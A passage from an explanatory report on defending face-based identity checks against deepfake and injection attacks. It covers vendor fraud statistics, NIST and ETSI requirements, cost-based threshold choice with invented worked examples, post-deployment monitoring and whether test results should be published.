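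Such growth can also reflect changes in the company. If a vendor faces 1,000 attacks every year and improves its detector so that it catches 800 instead of 200, it would report a 300% increase, even though attackers had done nothing new and fewer of them were succeeding. New customers would also raise the count, as would one gang that retried automatically.

Entrust's *Deepfakes social engineering and injection attacks on the rise* draws on the company's own identity checks in 195 countries between September 2024 and September 2025. The coverage is broad, but the data are limited to Entrust's customers and the fraud that Entrust recognised. In connection with a market report and buyers' guide, analysts at Goode Intelligence forecast more than 300 million injection attacks in 2028. This figure refers to attempts, so estimating losses from it would require knowing how many will succeed.

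Police and court cases are better evidence that attacks succeed, because investigators may be able to establish who lost money and how. The best-known case is the Hong Kong fraud of about $25 million, in which an employee made the payments after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues. David Yambay of iBeta describes it as a turning point for the industry. The case shows that false video can deceive a person, but the fraud did not require a biometric system to accept a face.

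Hong Kong police described a more relevant case in February 2024. Fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and had used deepfakes at least 20 times to trick facial recognition. This is direct evidence that criminals have tried the attack on financial services. However, the figures cover applications and registrations, not money lost, and they do not show whether the video was fed in behind the camera or played on a screen in front of it.

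A few cases are not enough to estimate a rate either. To estimate one, a bank would have to trace its confirmed fraud losses back to the sessions in which impostors opened the accounts, then work out how the false video entered each session. The vendor's count of blocked attempts omits these sessions because they were not blocked.

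## Deciding whether a system is good enough, and watching it in use

Official rules set a minimum standard, but the most detailed ones bind only certain organisations and contain few numerical limits. The buyer still has to decide which errors the service can tolerate, and how many, then check that the product stays within those limits.

### What the US rules require

NIST published the fourth revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025 (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines set minimum requirements for federal information systems other than national security systems, and other organisations may use them voluntarily. A federal agency therefore has to follow them even if it hires an outside identity service, but a commercial bank does not, unless a contract or another rule requires it. In the guidelines, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

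NIST's volume on opening accounts, SP 800-63A-4, requires PAD for remote biometric checks, with an IAPAR below 7% in a test that conforms to ISO/IEC 30107-3. FIDO also uses 7% but, unlike NIST, specifies the number of species and attempts. NIST sets no limit on how many genuine users PAD may reject, since its 1% limit on false non-matches covers only the matcher.

Other provisions partly fill these gaps. Independent bodies must test attack detection periodically, including how it performs across demographic groups. The identity service must also assess its biometric technology in conditions close to real use, with the devices its users are expected to have. For a service people use at home, a test on one phone in office light would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

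NIST requires controls against injection attacks and forged media but sets no maximum error rate for them. The service must look for signs, such as a virtual camera, that the images did not come from a genuine sensor, and analyse everything it receives for traces of manipulation. It must test the analysis software on forged and genuine material, and give the agency the miss rates on request. NIST recommends authenticating the camera but does not require it.

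SP 800-63B-4, the volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) on logging in, is looser. It requires PAD for faces but only recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and it also only recommends the 7% limit. An earlier draft was weaker on both points. Meier, commenting for the vendor FaceTec, objected that the draft made PAD optional and only recommended an IAPAR below 15%. However, the draft required a test to the ISO/IEC standard, which the final text only recommends.

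At login, a biometric may only supplement a physical authenticator, such as the user's phone, so an attacker needs both. The physical authenticator matters because the retry limits are generous. A system with PAD that meets NIST's criteria may allow ten consecutive failures before it imposes a delay, while other systems may allow five. At an IAPAR of 7%, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST describes these limits as upper bounds, and an operator whose product barely meets the 7% limit should allow fewer tries.

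### What the European rules require

Europe's most specific rules cover trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (TS 119 461, 2025) specifies how these providers should verify their subscribers' identities. To conform, a provider that checks people remotely against identity documents must use PAD, look for generated or altered faces, and defend against injection attacks.

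An accredited laboratory must test both defences before the end of 2026, and again at least every two years. For PAD, the laboratory uses ISO/IEC 19989-3, the method derived from Common Criteria. For injection, it uses the CEN specification, at the Substantial level for providers offering ETSI's Baseline level of identity proofing and at the High level for those offering Extended.

The choice of a Common Criteria method addresses a criticism of ordinary PAD tests. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) told NIST that these tests miss the vulnerabilities of the best products, whereas evaluators in a security evaluation look for them.

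ETSI sets no maximum APCER because it expects technical progress to make any fixed number obsolete. Instead, each provider states its own goals for APCER and BPCER, at least as good as industry best practice. Its test results must meet the APCER goal and should meet the BPCER goal. Because providers help to set their own pass mark, much depends on the auditor. In *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, the certification body LSTI describes using the laboratory's error rates as evidence in its audits.

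*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes TS 119 461 the reference standard for qualified trust service providers, which have official status under EU law. The regulation applies from 19 August 2027 and leaves the end-2026 dates for PAD and injection tests unchanged. Anyone who already claims conformity therefore faces the testing deadline first, as Singal (2026) noted in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*.

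| Rule | Whom it binds | Limit on presentation attacks | Injection attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63A-4, opening an account | US federal agencies, including when they use outside services | IAPAR below 7%, required | Controls required, with no error limit |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4, logging in | US federal agencies | IAPAR below 7%, recommended | Sensor checks recommended, and required if a central server compares the biometrics |
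| ETSI TS 119 461 | Providers that claim conformity, and qualified trust service providers from August 2027 | The provider's own APCER goal | Laboratory test at CEN Substantial or High |

None of these rules directly binds an ordinary European bank opening current accounts. Such a bank should follow the draft standards under the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which set common rules for checking documents, using official electronic credentials and onboarding customers by other digital means (Liang, 2026, *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*).

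### Choosing a threshold by cost

Within whatever limits apply, the operator can choose the threshold that costs least. If *b* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *F* the cost of a missed attack and *R* the cost of rejecting a genuine user, then:

expected cost per session = *b* × APCER × *F* + (1 − *b*) × BPCER × *R*

APCER here is the rate for the attack species that the detector misses most often. For a complete system facing impostors, IAPAR replaces APCER, and the false reject rate replaces BPCER.

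Suppose a bank and a border gate both use the invented detector from the earlier explanation of thresholds. At the bank, one application in 200 is an attack, a missed attack costs $5,000, and rejecting a genuine applicant costs $20 in staff time and lost business. At the gate, one traveller in 100,000 is an attacker, a missed attack costs $100,000, and a false alarm costs $3 in officer time.

| Threshold | APCER | BPCER | Bank's cost per 100,000 sessions | Gate's cost per 100,000 sessions |
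|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.4% | $308,000 | $13,200 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% | $170,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.7 | 2% | 4% | $130,000 | $14,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 15% | $311,000 | $45,500 |

The setting should be 0.7 for the bank and 0.5 for the gate. The gate's setting is more lenient, even though a missed attack there costs 20 times as much, because attacks there are 500 times rarer and an officer can resolve a false alarm cheaply.

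A stricter threshold is worth its cost when:

*bF* / [(1 − *b*)*R*] > rise in BPCER / fall in APCER

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raises BPCER by three percentage points and lowers APCER by four, so the right-hand side is 3/4, or 0.75. The left-hand side is 1.26 for the bank and 0.33 for the gate.

Operators rarely know the attack rate, but they can calculate how wrong their estimate would have to be to change the decision. For the bank, 0.7 is the cheapest of the four settings at any attack rate from about 0.3% to 2.8%. The gate's best setting is more sensitive to the attack rate, since 0.7 becomes cheaper once there are more than about two attackers per 100,000 travellers. The attack rate can also change after launch, because criminals who find a weak service will return to it.

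The formula includes only the harms that the operator counts. A bank may count a rejected applicant as $20 of lost business, but that person may be unable to receive wages, and the victim of an impostor may spend months clearing their name. Operators should therefore set a limit on wrongful rejections, overall and for each group of users, then choose the lowest-cost threshold that meets it.

### An invented supplier's dossier

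Suppose a supplier offers the bank a face detector that missed none of 300 attacks and had a BPCER of 2% in office light. The supplier's dossier contains no injection test results.

If the 300 attacks were independent and all of one species, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate would be 1%. If the laboratory divided them equally among six species, the limit for each species would be 5.8%.

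Howard and colleagues' low-light study gives a rough idea of what to expect at night. A BPCER of 2% means odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Four times those odds is 0.0816, which is a probability of 0.0816/1.0816, or about 7.5%. If 30% of customers apply in dim rooms, the overall rate is about 3.65%, so the bank would wrongly reject about 365 of every 10,000 genuine applicants instead of 200.

This product's BPCER could differ from 7.5%, because the fourfold rise is an average across products that varied widely. The 7.5% also leaves out automatic capture, which roughly doubled the odds in good light. If the two effects multiplied, the odds would rise eightfold and the BPCER would reach 14%, but Howard and colleagues did not measure the combination.

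The missing injection test is the most serious gap, because the bank's customers use their own phones. ANSSI and BSI consider both injection attack detection and PAD necessary in any video-based identity check for the European wallet.

| What the bank still does not know | How it could find out |
|---|---|
| Which species the attacks covered, and how many people they imitated | The full laboratory report |
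| Whether the zero misses and the 2% came from the same threshold and software version | The full laboratory report |
| How often the product rejects unassisted customers in dim rooms on their own phones | A trial with the bank's app |
| Whether it rejects older people or other groups more often | A trial with enough people in each group |
| How often an impostor would also pass the matcher, or succeed after several tries | A test of the full system |
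| Whether false video can enter behind the camera | An injection test on every platform the bank supports |
| How it will handle attacks that nobody has invented yet | No test can show this before purchase |

The bank should not sign a contract on this evidence. It should ask for the full report and an independent injection test, and run a trial in poor light. If the true BPCER in poor light is about 7.5%, roughly 400 genuine presentations would produce the 30 errors needed for a reasonable estimate. If the supplier loosens the threshold after a bad result, it would have to repeat the attack test, because the zero misses were measured at the original threshold.

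### Retesting after updates

A vendor can change a detector on its server without the bank noticing, so the contract should require notice of every update. NIST requires identity services to have a policy for telling agencies about such changes, and recommends internal tests that follow the vendor's update schedule. ETSI's specification requires laboratory tests every two years, which is too infrequent to be the only check, but it also requires systematic tests against updated reference data.

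For passive PAD, the bank can keep a private set of genuine and attack samples and run the old and new versions on both. It should look at every sample whose result changed, as well as the total. If the new version catches 15 attacks that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one caught, it catches five more overall, but the update may have opened a new weakness. For active PAD, the bank needs to repeat the test with volunteers.

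New phones and changes to the capture app can also alter the results, even when the detector stays the same, so the bank should track rejections by phone model, app version and time of day. In a comment on NIST's draft, Turbeville proposed measuring failures, abandoned sessions, fraud rates, time spent, cost per user and pass rates net of fraud. Abandoned sessions are easy to overlook because a customer who gives up isn't counted as a rejection.

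### Counting the attacks that got through

Missed attacks are hard to count because the system records them as genuine sessions. Investigators may not discover the fraud until months later, and they may be unable to tell whether the impostor used a mask, an injected video or a forged document. Some fraudulent accounts involve no presentation attack, because real people opened them with their own faces and then sold them. Attacks meant to conceal the attacker's own identity are even harder to trace because there is no impersonated victim to complain.

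The number of alarms is no substitute. It falls when attackers go elsewhere, but also when they find something the detector cannot catch.

The bank in the example can have staff review a random sample of accepted sessions, but missed attacks are rare. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank misses 10 of 500 attacks, and its accepted sessions total about 95,500. A sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including even one missed attack. For a 95% chance, staff would have to review about a quarter of all accepted sessions, and they would also have to recognise attacks that the detector missed. Mixing known attacks into the review queue shows how often reviewers miss them.

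Staff find more attacks for the same work if they first review the riskiest sessions, such as those with scores just above the threshold or several applications from one device. The bank still needs a random sample of the rest to estimate a total. Suppose staff review all of the 1,000 riskiest sessions and a random 2,000 of the others, or about one in 47. They find six attacks in the first group and one in the second. The one attack in the sample represents about 47 in the full second group, so the estimated total is 53. If the sample had not included that attack, the estimate would have been six. Because a single session can change the estimate this much, the bank should report it as a wide range.

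Staged attacks by authorised testers give a more reliable miss rate because the bank knows how many there were, but the rate covers only the attacks the testers chose. Review also requires the bank to keep images of its customers. NIST requires informed consent and a published retention period for biometric data, and ETSI notes that rules may require, permit or forbid keeping the images, depending on the setting.

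Victims can report some of the cases that sampling misses. NIST requires identity services to notify people at a validated address when someone has completed an identity check in their name, and to explain how to dispute it. Above the lowest assurance level, the notice must go to a postal address or phone number, not just an email address. The service must also give victims a way to report fraud, investigate their reports, and tell the agency about suspected and confirmed cases. The bank should trace each confirmed case back to the original session, and from there to others that used the same device or similar images.

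### A way back for genuine users, and a second line of defence

People whom the detector wrongly rejects need another way to prove who they are, besides trying again. NIST requires a complaints procedure that is easy to find and use. It also recommends trusted referees, who are staff trained to make risk-based decisions about applicants who cannot complete the normal process. At login, the service must always offer an option that uses no biometrics.

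Attackers can also use the fallback, and may fail the automatic check on purpose to reach a person they hope to persuade. Staff therefore need the results of the failed checks, training in recognising forged media, and the authority to refuse. A fallback that asks only for a date of birth would undo the detector's protection.

A cheap and reliable fallback also changes the best threshold. If it cut the bank's cost of a wrongful rejection from $20 to $3, a threshold of 0.9 would become the cheapest. But about 15,000 of every 100,000 people would then need the fallback, so the bank would need enough capacity to serve them.

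Other safeguards should limit the damage when an attack succeeds. NIST recommends checking whether someone has recently moved the applicant's phone number to another device, how long the applicant has held the account or phone service, and whether one device is making many applications. These checks do not depend on the face, so a better mask or deepfake does not defeat them. A bank can also limit transfers from new accounts for the first few weeks, which lowers *F* in the cost formula. The bank should decide in advance who may tighten the threshold, suspend remote applications or freeze accounts if a new attack appears.

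### Whether to publish names and attack details

Testers have to decide whether to name the products they tested. Naming them lets buyers compare products without relying on vendors' announcements, as buyers had to after the anonymous DHS rounds. It also rewards vendors that improve.

Vendors object to publishing results with names attached, saying that a poor result can mislead buyers after the vendor has fixed the fault, and that criminals can use it to choose which companies' customers to attack. Naming entrants may also discourage some from joining a voluntary test. NIST's face test named every algorithm and still drew 82 entries, so this last objection is not decisive. However, those entries were prototypes, and a test of products on sale might deter more vendors.

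Whether to publish how to carry out an attack is a separate decision. Other researchers need details to reproduce the result, developers need them to repair their products, and buyers may need them to judge whether the attack matters to them. But a full description also saves criminals the work of discovering the attack and lets vendors tune their products to the next test. Publication can also leave users exposed for a long time, because a fault in a phone's sensor may be fixable only by replacing the phone.

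NIST's guidelines require identity services to publish at least a summary of their biometric test results. A service doesn't have to publish which kinds of forged media it tested or the miss rate for each, but it must give those details to any agency that relies on the service and requests them.

The case for keeping attack methods secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the names of weak products secret. Criminals can test a product by opening accounts, but most buyers have no laboratory, so hiding the names harms buyers more than attackers. Testers should publish the product, its version, the general class of each attack and the error rate for each species. They should give the method only to the vendor and to other laboratories under a confidentiality agreement, and give the vendor a fixed period to repair the fault before they publish the result. Without a deadline, a vendor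 could keep selling a product it knows is vulnerable.
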